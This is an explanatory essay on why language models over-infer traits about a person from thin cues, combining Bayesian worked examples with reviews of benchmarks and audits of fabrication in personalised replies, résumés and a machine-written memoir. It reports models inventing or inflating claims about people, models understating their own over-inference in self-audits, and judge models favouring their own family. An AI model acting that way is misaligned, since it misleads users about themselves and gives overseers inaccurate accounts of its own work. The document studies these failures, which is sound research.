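# Why language models over-generalise about a person from a single cue

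## What a single cue does and does not support

Over-inference is the mistake of stating something about a person that the available evidence does not support. Large language models make this mistake about their users and about the people those users describe. For example, a user named Maya might ask an assistant for help with a notice to her customers and paste in a one-line biography: "Maya runs a bakery in Leeds, studied psychology for a year, and keeps bees." If the reply begins "With your expertise in psychology...", the assistant has over-inferred, because Maya said only that she had studied it for a year. If a friend had pasted the same line and the assistant had credited Maya with expertise, it would have made the same mistake about a third party.

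The clause about psychology is a cue, a piece of text that gives evidence about what a person is like. It supports some conclusions about Maya. How many it supports, and how strongly, depends partly on how common psychological expertise is and partly on who tends to write such a clause.

### What the model has to go on

A language model reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece (a word or part of a word) is. Software then picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up a reply. The model learns to do this in pretraining, when its developer has it predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short explainer from the company that makes Claude, contrasts this process with ordinary programming and calls the resulting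 assistants "grown".

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so given Maya's biography, it might produce more biography. In post-training, the developer trains it further, typically on sample replies and on ratings of its own replies, until it answers requests as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. The same ability may extend to the person described in the text. The model would then treat that person as an instance of a latent type, an unobserved kind of person that would explain the text so far.

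The assistant answers Maya from its input context, which is all the text available to it at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any stored notes about the user, and the biography. That context contains only fourteen words and a request that are specific to Maya. Anything else in the reply about her must come from patterns in what other people have written about other people.

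### Four kinds of claim

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, sort claims about a user into four classes, which they use to score models on their benchmark, MirageBench. Applied to Maya, the classes look like this:

| Class | Relation to the evidence | A claim about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates it | "You have studied some psychology" |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step beyond it | "You were once curious about the subject" |
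| Stereotype | Puts a belief about a group in place of evidence about the individual | "You are a good listener" |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in it | "You counsel your customers" |

Claims labelled stereotype or fabricated count as over-inference, while those labelled grounded or reasonable do not. Each test user in MirageBench has a full profile, but Sun and colleagues showed the models only three facts about the user, and the label depends only on those facts. A stereotype claim that happens to match the hidden profile still counts as over-inference, because a real assistant has no profile to consult. Maya may well be a good listener, but an assistant that told her so would be right only by luck.

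The border between reasonable and stereotype is less firm than it looks in a table. "You were once curious about the subject" also relies on a belief about a group, that people who take up a subject usually have some interest in it. It counts as reasonable because the belief holds for nearly everyone in the group, whereas plenty of people who try psychology are poor listeners. The classes therefore divide up a scale of probability, and Sun and colleagues call this boundary the finest in the scheme and the one where models err most often.

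One of their own examples is debatable. They class as reasonable the claim that a user "might be a night owl", based on a single message about watching anime until four in the morning. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting attributes of users from their conversations and asked human annotators whether the conversations supported each one. From one translation request, the model concluded that a user "is learning French". Zhang and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, which means stretching narrow evidence into a stable trait. It was the most common problem among the 1,225 attributes that annotators were unsure about, at 53.9% by a count they made with GPT-5.4. One late night and one translation are about equally thin evidence of a habit, so a good part of the difference between the two claims is the word "might".

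"With your expertise in psychology" doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes. Maya did study psychology, but the phrase presents one year of past study as current expertise. The error is easy to miss because somebody checking the reply for inventions will look for things that are absent from the biography, and psychology is in it. It is also easy to miss because it comes before the advice, which is the part the reader wants to weigh.

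An experiment on résumés suggests that such errors easily get past a careful reader. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had a model rewrite ten synthetic résumés to suit job descriptions, then corrected the output against a list of the true facts, following a fixed checking order that included a step for qualifiers. Takano removed all six invented identities but caught only 12 of the 22 cases in which the model had dropped a limiting word such as "basic". The numbers are small and there was only one reviewer, so the exact rate means little, but Takano missed these cases despite having the true facts and instructions to check for dropped qualifiers. Takano also added a requirement to each job description that the candidate did not meet. The model most readily credited candidates with the requirements closest to their real experience, for instance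 by recasting marketing work as employer-branding strategy. Expertise is similarly close to a year of study, so a model may credit someone with the first when they have only the second.

### The word and the sentence

How far should the clause move a reader towards believing that Maya is an expert? The answer takes two quantities. The base rate is how common the trait is in the relevant population before anyone reads a cue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the cue appears among people with the trait than among people without it. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines them:

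odds of the trait after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of people who write short biographies are experts in psychology, and that the word "psychology" appears in 60% of the experts' biographies and 3% of everyone else's. The word is then 20 times as common in experts' biographies, a likelihood ratio of 20. Among 100,000 people, 600 of the 1,000 experts use the word, and so do 2,970 of the 99,000 others. Experts therefore make up 600 of the 3,570 people who use it, or about 17%.

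The word makes expertise about seventeen times as probable as before, but the odds are still nearly five to one against it. With a base rate of 1%, a cue has to be more than 99 times as common among experts as among others for expertise to be more likely than not.

But Maya's full statement was that she studied psychology *for a year*, and she mentioned no degree, job or practice in it. If statements like that appear in 0.5% of experts' biographies and 0.5% of other people's, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement doesn't change the probability that she is an expert.

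| What the reader treats as the cue | Experts' biographies | Others' biographies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "psychology" anywhere | 60% | 3% | 20 | 17% |
| "Psychology" in a clause like Maya's | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 1% |
| "Psychology" in any other clause | 59.5% | 2.5% | 23.8 | 19% |

The top row combines the two rows below it. Its ratio of 20 is an average over every clause in which the word occurs, and most of the experts in that average wrote something like "has a doctorate in psychology" or "teaches psychology at a university". A reader who reacts to the word alone applies evidence about those people to Maya, an error that reading the whole sentence corrects.

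Assuming that equal shares of experts and other people would write a clause like Maya's, if anything, overstates the probability that she is an expert, because few experts would sum up their training as a year of study. If experts wrote such clauses a fifth as often as other people do, the ratio would be 0.2 and the probability that she is an expert would fall to about 0.2%.

### Real base rates

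One strict definition of "expert" is a practitioner psychologist registered with the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates the profession in the United Kingdom. According to HCPC's *Register summary* (2025), there were 31,376 on the register in December 2025, or roughly one person in 2,200 in a country of nearly 70 million. From that base rate, even a cue with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that someone is an expert in this sense to only about 0.9%.

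Maya did study the subject, though, so a better comparison is with other people who did. *The right track* (Palmer, Schlepper and colleagues, 2021), a Nuffield Trust report commissioned by the British Psychological Society, estimates that about 6% of UK psychology graduates become registered psychologists. It divides the 1,139 people with UK first degrees who joined the register in 2019–20 by the 17,990 who had graduated in psychology five years earlier. Some of the new registrants will have taken a first degree in another subject, so the true share could be lower. American figures are roughly similar. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree* (2024), 3% of workers with a psychology degree are classed as "psychologists, all other", which excludes clinical and school psychologists.

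The six per cent figure applies to people who finished a psychology degree, which is a much stronger cue than Maya's. According to Palmer and colleagues, 23,900 students start a psychology degree each year and about 3,600 drop out. If Maya dropped out, she lacks both the accredited degree that clinical, counselling and educational psychology normally require and the doctoral qualification that comes after it.

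A year of psychology could also mean a conversion course, which lets graduates of other subjects enter the profession and often takes a year full-time. Her clause allows for that, though someone with a Master's would probably have mentioned it. Registration is also a narrow test of expertise. In a survey that Palmer and colleagues cite, 59% of psychology graduates considered their job to be in the field of psychology, far more than ever register. A looser definition of expertise raises the base rate but makes "expertise" a weaker compliment.

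### What Maya chose to mention

Maya chose what to put in her biography, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. She could have mentioned her school, her siblings or her first job, but from thousands of true facts she picked a bakery, a year of psychology and some bees. A fact she mentions is therefore more informative than the same fact drawn at random from her records. Her mention of the psychology course shows that she took it, as a random draw would, and also suggests that it still matters to her.

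In another invented example, a quarter of the people who once studied psychology for a year still follow the subject. Of that quarter, 30% mention it in a short biography, compared with 3% of those who have lost interest. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a mention raises the odds of continuing interest from 1:3 to 10:3, and the probability from 25% to 77%. The clerk's draw would have left it at 25%. It is therefore fair to tell Maya that psychology seems to interest her still. Her choice is much weaker evidence of expertise, because an expert would normally have had something better to mention.

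The absence of a credential from her biography is also evidence. Suppose that, among people whose biographies contain the word "psychology", 90% of experts also mention a degree, a post or a practice, while 80% of non-experts mention none, mostly because they have none. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of one eighth (10% / 80%), which lowers the 17% from the previous calculation to about 2.5%. Multiplying by a further ratio for the words "for a year" would count some of the evidence twice, because that modest wording and the missing credential carry much of the same information.

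How strongly an omission counts as evidence also depends on where the biography appears. A psychologist who left practice to bake bread might well leave a doctorate off the bakery's website, but its absence from a clinic's staff page would be close to decisive evidence that the person does not have one.

People also overstate or understate what they do mention. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested language models on judging seniority from résumés. They name overstated experience as one of the main difficulties, and they built test cases of both exaggerated qualifications and understated seniority. If most people round up, "a year" is probably the most that Maya could claim, but if some round down, she may have a little more experience than that. The résumé evidence applies only loosely to her, though, because résumé writers want a job and a baker introducing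 herself has less reason to exaggerate.

### Neighbouring errors

Over-inference differs from hallucination in the usual sense, which is confidently stating something false about the world, though the two are easy to confuse. If an assistant places Leeds in Scotland, a reader can check an atlas, but no reference work covers Maya's education. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), on automated résumé rewriting, treats the candidate's own history, which the model receives as input, as the ground truth. Takano therefore classes invented résumé content as a failure of faithfulness, meaning a conflict with the source text, and uses factuality only for conflicts with world knowledge.

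Some unsupported claims are also impossible, so a reader can catch them without knowing the person. *Grounded Optimization* gives the example of a model that adds LangChain, a programming tool released in late 2022, to the description of a job held in 2018. Anyone who knows the release date can spot the error. "Expertise in psychology" is harder to catch because a baker in Leeds could have it. A reader can tell that the assistant had no grounds for the claim only by checking the biography.

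Bias between groups is a property of many answers taken together. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) study how models infer a user's background from indirect cues and adapt their answers to it. Their opening example is the question "What color is a football?", where the American spelling makes "brown" the apt reply. To test for this effect, they write pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different cues to the user's background, then check whether the replies differ by more than chance. Such a test can reveal a gap between groups even if no reply contains a false statement about a person, as with "brown", which describes only the football.

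An assistant can also over-generalise without treating groups differently. If it credited every one-year student with expertise, regardless of sex, class or nationality, it would show no gap between groups but would be wrong about nearly all the students. The two problems overlap in the stereotype class, where the assistant bases its claim about an individual on a belief about their group.

Adapting to a cue is not a fault in itself. Jin and colleagues regard it as good for users when the answer fits their variety of English, and as harmful when the quality of educational help varies with their apparent social background. An assistant that used the term "cognitive bias" with Maya without defining it would be making a low-risk guess about her year of study. If she did not know the term, she could ask, and the assistant would have said nothing false about her.

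## How often models make unsupported claims about a person

MirageBench, published by Sun and colleagues in August 2026, is the first benchmark built to count over-inference directly. They gave each model three facts, as many as there are in Maya's biography (the bakery, the year of psychology and the bees). They then asked it to write something personal and counted the claims that went beyond those facts. All the benchmark's evidence concerns the user, who is invented.

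### Three facts and six requests

Each of the 150 people in MirageBench has a hidden profile of 15 attributes, such as diet, relationship status and exercise habits, and three first-person remarks supposedly made to an assistant. Sun and colleagues wrote eight of these people by hand, took 70 from an existing collection and generated the other 72 with a language model. Fifty fit the usual associations with their job or demographic group, fifty go against them, and fifty do neither. Alex, one of the stereotypical people, is a software engineer who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over the coffee. Derek, one of the counter-stereotypical people, mentions a pupil who has learned to tie their shoes, a scarf he knitted for his girlfriend and a 500-pound deadlift.

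Twelve models from seven families, dating from 2024 to June 2026, received the three remarks and an instruction to be "specific and personalized". For every person, each model wrote a dating profile, a weekend itinerary for an unfamiliar city, a letter of recommendation, a suggestion for a $100 birthday gift, a description of the person's home, and a guess at what stresses them most.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, served as the judge. It split each reply into separate claims about the user and sorted them into the four classes (grounded, reasonable, stereotype and fabricated), going only by the three remarks. The score for a model is then

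over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

In total the judge labelled 143,616 claims, or about 13 per reply.

### Between a third and a half of all claims

On average, the models over-inferred in 41.6% of their claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest, at 48.7%. On average, only about a quarter of a model's claims restated what the user had said.

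Fabrication, at 31.1% of claims, was about three times as common as stereotyping, at 10.5%. These labels describe a claim's content, not what led the model to write it, so cues may have prompted some of the fabrications too, through associations that the judge didn't recognise. The two classes are also hard to tell apart. One user had mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and improvising on the piano, and a model claimed that this person drinks coffee in coffee houses. The judge called the claim a stereotype, while a human annotator called it a fabrication.

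The rates differ much more between requests than between models:

| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| What stresses me most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
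| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

A model can choose a gift based on a stated hobby, but it has to guess when describing a home it has no information about. Even Qwen3-8B over-inferred less when choosing gifts (34.2%) than Gemini 3.1 Pro did when describing homes (52.5%). The overall rate of about 42% therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests, and it would be much lower for an assistant used mostly for gift ideas.

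Suppose Maya asks for a description of her home and the reply makes six claims. She runs a bakery and keeps bees (both grounded). She probably has some of her own honey in the cupboard (reasonable). Her kitchen is the room where everyone gathers (a stereotype about bakers). Her walls are exposed brick and a rescue dog sleeps by the door (both fabricated). Three of the six claims are unsupported, so the rate is 50%. If the reply had also mentioned two more grounded details, Leeds and the year of psychology, the rate would have been three in eight, or 37.5%, with the same three unsupported claims.

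The ranking of the models also depends on whether unsupported claims are measured by rate or by number. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate but made about 4,550 unsupported claims. GPT-5.4-nano had a slightly higher rate, 37.6%, but made only about 2,930 because it said less about the user.

### The same models, asked directly

Sun and colleagues also gave the models the three remarks and asked them to list every claim they could "reasonably infer". The models had to label each claim as stated by the user or inferred, and explain their reasoning. This time the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

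This figure and the 41.6% probably measure different things, although Sun and colleagues conclude from the apparently very large drop that the models apply the same knowledge unequally in the two settings. The judge also checked claims against the hidden profile, sorting them into correct, partially correct, incorrect and unverifiable, and the paper does not define "incorrect" for the direct question as over-inference. If it means a conflict with the profile, exposed brick would count as over-inference in a description of Maya's home, but it would not count as incorrect in a list if her profile had no entry for walls. Models are probably more careful when asked what they can infer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

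In another test, Sun and colleagues showed each model its own reply and asked it to extract its claims about the user and sort them into the four classes. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, whereas the judge put the figure at 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 erred in the other direction, labelling 58.2% as over-inference compared with the judge's 43.1%.

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the self-reported rates and the judge's rates was −0.60, on a scale from 1 when two orderings match to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most according to the judge. But with only twelve models, several of them from the same families, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The wide spread of the self-reported rates is firmer evidence that they reflect how strictly a model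 marks more than how it writes. They range from 13% to 58%, while the judge's range only from 35% to 49%.

Self-audits were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. Qwen3.6-Plus's self-audits gave a reply with an over-inference rate above the model's median a worse score than one with a rate below it about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight of the twelve models reached 75% or more, but Qwen3-8B reached only 58%.

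Some of this success may only reflect differences between types of reply. Descriptions of homes are so much worse than gift suggestions that a model would do fairly well just by giving all its home descriptions low marks. The test also doesn't show whether a model can pick out the bad claims within a reply. GPT-5.5 split an average reply into about 34 claims where the judge found 12, so Sun and colleagues could not match the labels claim by claim.

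### Eight rounds of notes

In a small pilot, twelve models updated their notes on a user over eight rounds, each time receiving their existing notes and a new remark. GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Nine of the twelve models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4-nano's count rose only from 14.5 to 15 because it replaced about four-fifths of its notes every round.

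The growth in these counts is weak evidence that models make unsupported claims. The pilot had only two invented users, and the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The counts also cover every inferred attribute, including reasonable ones.

Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later remark contradicted it, even though the prompt allowed this. In the second round, for example, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the note in the seventh round, when the user described visiting a big city for the first time.

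### Claims that the request calls for

Sun and colleagues told the judge to treat the user's request as context and never as evidence. A claim that the three remarks don't support therefore counts as over-inference, even if the request nearly requires it. A reply to a request for a weekend itinerary implied that the user was planning a weekend trip, and both the judge and the human annotator labelled this as fabricated. A dating profile contained another fabricated claim, that the user was looking to meet someone with the same passion for adventure. The model added the passion for adventure, but a person who asks for a dating profile is presumably looking to meet someone.

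They defend this rule by arguing that a real assistant has no special access to its user's intentions. This defence is weak when the user has just typed the request. They accept that the rule makes the rates for such requests an upper bound, but they don't report how many claims it affects.

Two of the six requests openly invite a guess, one about what the user's home looks like and the other about what causes the user the most stress. Maya would hardly feel misled if she asked the first question and read about exposed brick, though she would have more reason to object if the same detail appeared in a notice to her customers. The 58% for homes is therefore a poor measure of how often an assistant misleads people. The gift request, at 27%, is closer to a request for ordinary advice, although the models were still following an instruction to be personal.

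### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on the exact class for 89.8% of the claims, and on whether a claim was over-inference for 95.0%. Because the annotator followed the same rule about requests, this agreement shows that the judge applied the rule as intended, but doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

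Even an accurate judge gives a biased overall rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain. Applied to over-inference, their argument starts from two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The judge's reported rate combines the unsupported claims it catches with the supported ones it flags by mistake:

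reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a corrected estimate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sun and colleagues did not make this correction, but their 400 claims allow a rough version of it. They drew 100 claims from each of the judge's four classes, so the sample needs reweighting to match how common each class is in the full results:

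| Judge's label | Average share of a model's claims | Annotator called it over-inference | Contribution to the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 25.9% | 0 of 100 | 0.0% |
| Reasonable | 32.5% | 14 of 100 | 4.6% |
| Stereotype | 10.5% | 94 of 100 | 9.9% |
| Fabricated | 31.1% | 100 of 100 | 31.1% |

The contributions add up to about 45.5%, so the judge was slightly too lenient by the annotator's standard. The formula gives the same result. The reweighted sample implies a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 98.8%, and (0.416 + 0.988 − 1) / (0.900 + 0.988 − 1) = 0.455. Most of the correction depends on the 14 claims in the second row. Allowing for chance variation in that row, the true figure by this annotator's standard could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 48%.

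Comparisons between models need more care, because the judge may mark some models' answers more accurately than others'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when marking one model's answers and 0.38 when marking another's. When a judge's quality varies like this, using a single human-checked sample to correct both models' results can produce serious errors. In the biology test, it identified the wrong model as the more accurate, with high confidence. The MirageBench judge scores about 0.89 overall, so any variation between models would distort the comparison far less. Still, 400 claims spread over twelve models come to about 33 each, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate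 on all of them. The 0.3-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap of more than 13 points between either of them and Qwen3-8B is probably real.

Claude Opus 4.6 also had a judge from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models choose between pairs of answers. Each judge chose its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other three judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own families. Claude Opus 4.6 came second in MirageBench, 2.2 points ahead of the next model, so a preference as large as those in *Who Judges Matters* could change its position. The effect may well be smaller here, because checking a claim against three short remarks leaves less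 room for taste than choosing the better of two answers. Takano avoided the problem in the résumé experiment by having a Google model judge the output of an Anthropic one.

A more basic worry is that MirageBench had only one annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether a model can replace human labellers. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. Researchers then leave out one person at a time and check whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. MirageBench has enough examples for this test but too few annotators, so we don't know whether a second annotator would have agreed with the first as often as the judge did.

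People may not agree on which claims about a person are supported. Zhang and colleagues had three people check the attributes that a model had extracted from a mix of real and synthetic conversations. Their agreement was only 0.314 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The MirageBench judge and annotator reached 0.900 on the two-way decision, but their task was easier because they had detailed rules to follow and only three remarks to check instead of a long conversation. The high figure may partly reflect those rules, and people without them might judge some claims differently.

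Some claims may not have a single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters should be able to mark every label they find reasonable. In their experiment on toxic comments, the usual method of checking against one label per item selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. For example, one annotator might call "your expertise in psychology" a loose paraphrase of Maya's biography, and another might call it a stereotype about people who study psychology, but the MirageBench annotator had to choose one of four options.

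### People who defy expectations

Models over-inferred in 44.8% of their claims about the stereotypical people and in 37.0% of their claims about the counter-stereotypical ones. The gap appeared in all twelve models. The stereotype class accounts for about two-thirds of it, at 12.7% of claims for the stereotypical people and 7.6% for the counter-stereotypical ones, and fabrication accounts for the rest.

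The models could not see the hidden profiles, so any difference in what they wrote must come from the three remarks, not from how unusual the person actually is. Derek's remarks are themselves unusual. Knitting and a 500-pound deadlift don't together fit a common stereotype, which may keep a model closer to what he said. His remarks may also contain more useful information. For instance, the remark about the scarf shows whether he is single, which a model might otherwise have got wrong when writing a dating profile or guessing about his home life.

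The judge saw the profiles because it used them to check accuracy, and this could have affected some borderline labels. Any such effect would probably have narrowed the gap, because stereotyped guesses conflict more often with the profiles of people who don't fit stereotypes.

For neutral people, 43.9% of the claims were unsupported, almost as high a rate as for stereotypical people. Models therefore over-generalise even when the remarks don't fit a strong stereotype. Only remarks that clashed with a stereotype lowered the rate much, and even then more than a third of the claims lacked support. Maya's bakery, bees and year of psychology clash with very little, so they probably wouldn't do much to prevent unsupported claims about her.

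### An audited autobiography

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, reports a much higher figure, 96.7%, for AI-written entries about her own life. In 2025 she had several OpenAI models draft a page-a-day book of 366 first-person entries, each built around a memory. The models received a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. The documented inputs did not include her memoirs or her other published writing. In July 2026 AI agents compared the central scene of each entry with those records and gave it one of four verdicts:

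| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to tie it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The 96.7% is the total of the last three rows. An entry fails unless the records confirm its scene, so a true memory that Renze never wrote down would also fail. She therefore calls the figure a verification-failure rate and uses "fabricated" only for the 19 days that the records contradict.

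In MirageBench, Sun and colleagues check whether the model's input supports a claim, while Renze checks whether an outside record confirms it. A lucky guess would count as over-inference in MirageBench but as verified in Renze's audit.

Some of the contradicted entries look much like over-inference from a cue. Renze had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and the entries describe her crossing oceans and preparing to sail to New Zealand. Others mention a trip "with the kids", though she has no children. The logs don't include everything the models had read about her, so it is hard to tell which details led to which false claims.

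Two more AI raters each checked a random sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original verdict on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases, but so few scenes were verified that a rater who marked every scene as not verified would have agreed about as often. They agreed less often on which of the four verdicts to give. For example, one entry had Renze working 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote, where she had in fact worked. The original verdict was unverified, but both new raters called it weak.

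Renze then gave the original inputs for 60 of the days to two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the records confirmed none of the scenes they wrote. The template called for a personal memory, but the models had almost nothing to base one on, so they could have written a verifiable scene only by luck. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records, 10 of its 60 scenes were confirmed. The audit is good evidence that models will write a stranger's memories on request, but much weaker evidence of how often they get a person wrong when nobody has asked for a story.

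### Counting claims and counting documents

Takano found at least one unsupported claim about the candidate in 58 of 60 rewritten résumés, which by coincidence is also 96.7%. The share of texts with at least one unsupported claim rises with their length, so counting by the reply would make almost any model look equally bad. If each claim in a MirageBench reply had a 41.6% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a reply with 13 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.584¹³).

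The number of unsupported claims per document is more informative than the share of documents with at least one. Takano's résumés averaged 6.80 unsupported claims. When Takano ran a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on 20 résumés, the share with at least one was still 90%, but the average fell by nearly a third, to 4.65.

Neither count measures how serious the errors are. Of the 408 problems in Takano's 60 résumés, 237 were new claims with no basis in the original, and another 81 were alterations of true claims, such as a larger role or a better result. Calling Maya's year of study "expertise" is an alteration.

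The candidates in Takano's résumés and the users in MirageBench are fictional, which may make the problem look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues' annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Llama 3.3 70B extracted both sets, so the difference comes from the conversations. Real users change the subject, paste in other people's text and ask for things on behalf of someone else. In one case, the model took five years of marketing experience from a prompt for a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user.

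## How predicting text leads from one cue to a type of person

One explanation of over-inference starts from the pretraining task. A language model only has to predict the next word, but guessing what sort of person a text describes improves its predictions.

### Why it helps to guess who a text is about

The details in a document about one person usually fit together. If a biography opens with a job at a hospital, its later sentences are more likely to mention patients or a doctorate than baking. A reader who works out early what sort of person the biography describes can therefore predict the rest better than one who takes each sentence separately.

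Pretraining rewards a model for inferring the type of person a text describes, because doing so improves its predictions. After each word, the training software penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next sentence mentions patients in 30% of psychology experts' biographies but in only 1% of biographies overall. When an expert's biography does mention patients, a model that ignores the type of person has predicted 1% and receives a penalty of 6.6 bits (using logarithms to base 2), while a model that has recognised the expert has predicted 30% and receives a penalty of 1.7 bits. Over many biographies, training therefore favours any internal computation that tracks the type of person.

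The argument extends beyond biographies. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events it describes, as well as about which words tend to occur together. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. What comes next depends on David's motives, so a model has to take them into account to continue the story well.

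### A prediction as an average over types

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) puts this idea into mathematical form to explain in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without further training. When GPT-3 is given text saying that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", it gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggest that the model infers a hidden concept behind the examples, in this case the short encyclopaedia biography, which typically goes from name to nationality to occupation.

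With types of person in place of concepts, their formula is

p(next words | text) = Σ p(next words | type, text) × p(type | text)

The sum runs over all the types. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also covers concepts that shade into one another.) The first factor is the probability of the next words if the person is of that type, and the second is the probability of the type given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to

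p(text | type) × p(type)

This extends the odds calculation for Maya to more than two possibilities. Applying it to types of person stretches the original idea, because Xie and colleagues use "concept" to mean something that governs a whole document, such as a genre or a format.

The best prediction is an average over types of people, even though Maya can only be one type. Suppose a share *s* of texts like this one continue with a certain word, and the model gives that word probability *q*. Its average penalty is −*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* equals *s*. Since the texts come from a mixture of people, *s* is an average over the types in the mixture. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove the general version for any model that minimises this penalty in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Their proof identifies the ideal predictor, given unlimited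 data and capacity, but does not establish how close a real network comes to it.

### Maya as one of three types

Suppose there are three types of people: psychology experts, people who have studied some psychology, and people with no connection to it. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Type | Share of people | Biographies containing "psychology" | Such biographies per 100,000 people | Probability of the type after the word |
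|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1% | 60% | 600 | 17% |
| Some study | 9% | 25% | 2,250 | 63% |
| No link | 90% | 0.8% | 720 | 20% |

On these figures, the most probable type is the correct one. A model that used this calculation and reported the most probable type would describe Maya accurately, even if it used only one word of her biography.

The formula turns these probabilities into a prediction about the next sentence. Suppose that it mentions patients in 30% of experts' biographies, 2% of those of people with some study, and 0.5% of the rest. The prediction is then

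0.17 × 30% + 0.63 × 2% + 0.20 × 0.5% ≈ 6%

Before the word "psychology" appeared, the same sum gave about 1%. Experts account for nearly four-fifths of the new figure, although they are only a sixth of the people who use the word. An unlikely type of person can therefore account for most continuations of a particular kind. If a sentence about Maya's patients appears, it probably came from the wrong type.

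### When experts fill the training text

In the formula, the starting share p(type) is each type's share of the people described in the training text, who aren't a fair sample of the public. Experts are probably over-represented, because universities, publishers and conference organisers print biographies of people for their professional standing. Few print one of a baker who once took a psychology course.

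Suppose that experts make up 10% of the people with biographies in the training text instead of 1%, while the other two types keep their proportions to each other. After the word "psychology", the probability of expertise is

(10% × 60%) / (10% × 60% + 8.2% × 25% + 81.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 69%

The probability of some study falls from 63% to 24%, though nothing about Maya has changed. These figures are also invented. An answer of 69% would be right for someone picked at random from the biographies in the training text, but it's wrong for Maya because she comes from a different population, the people who ask an assistant for help with a notice to their customers.

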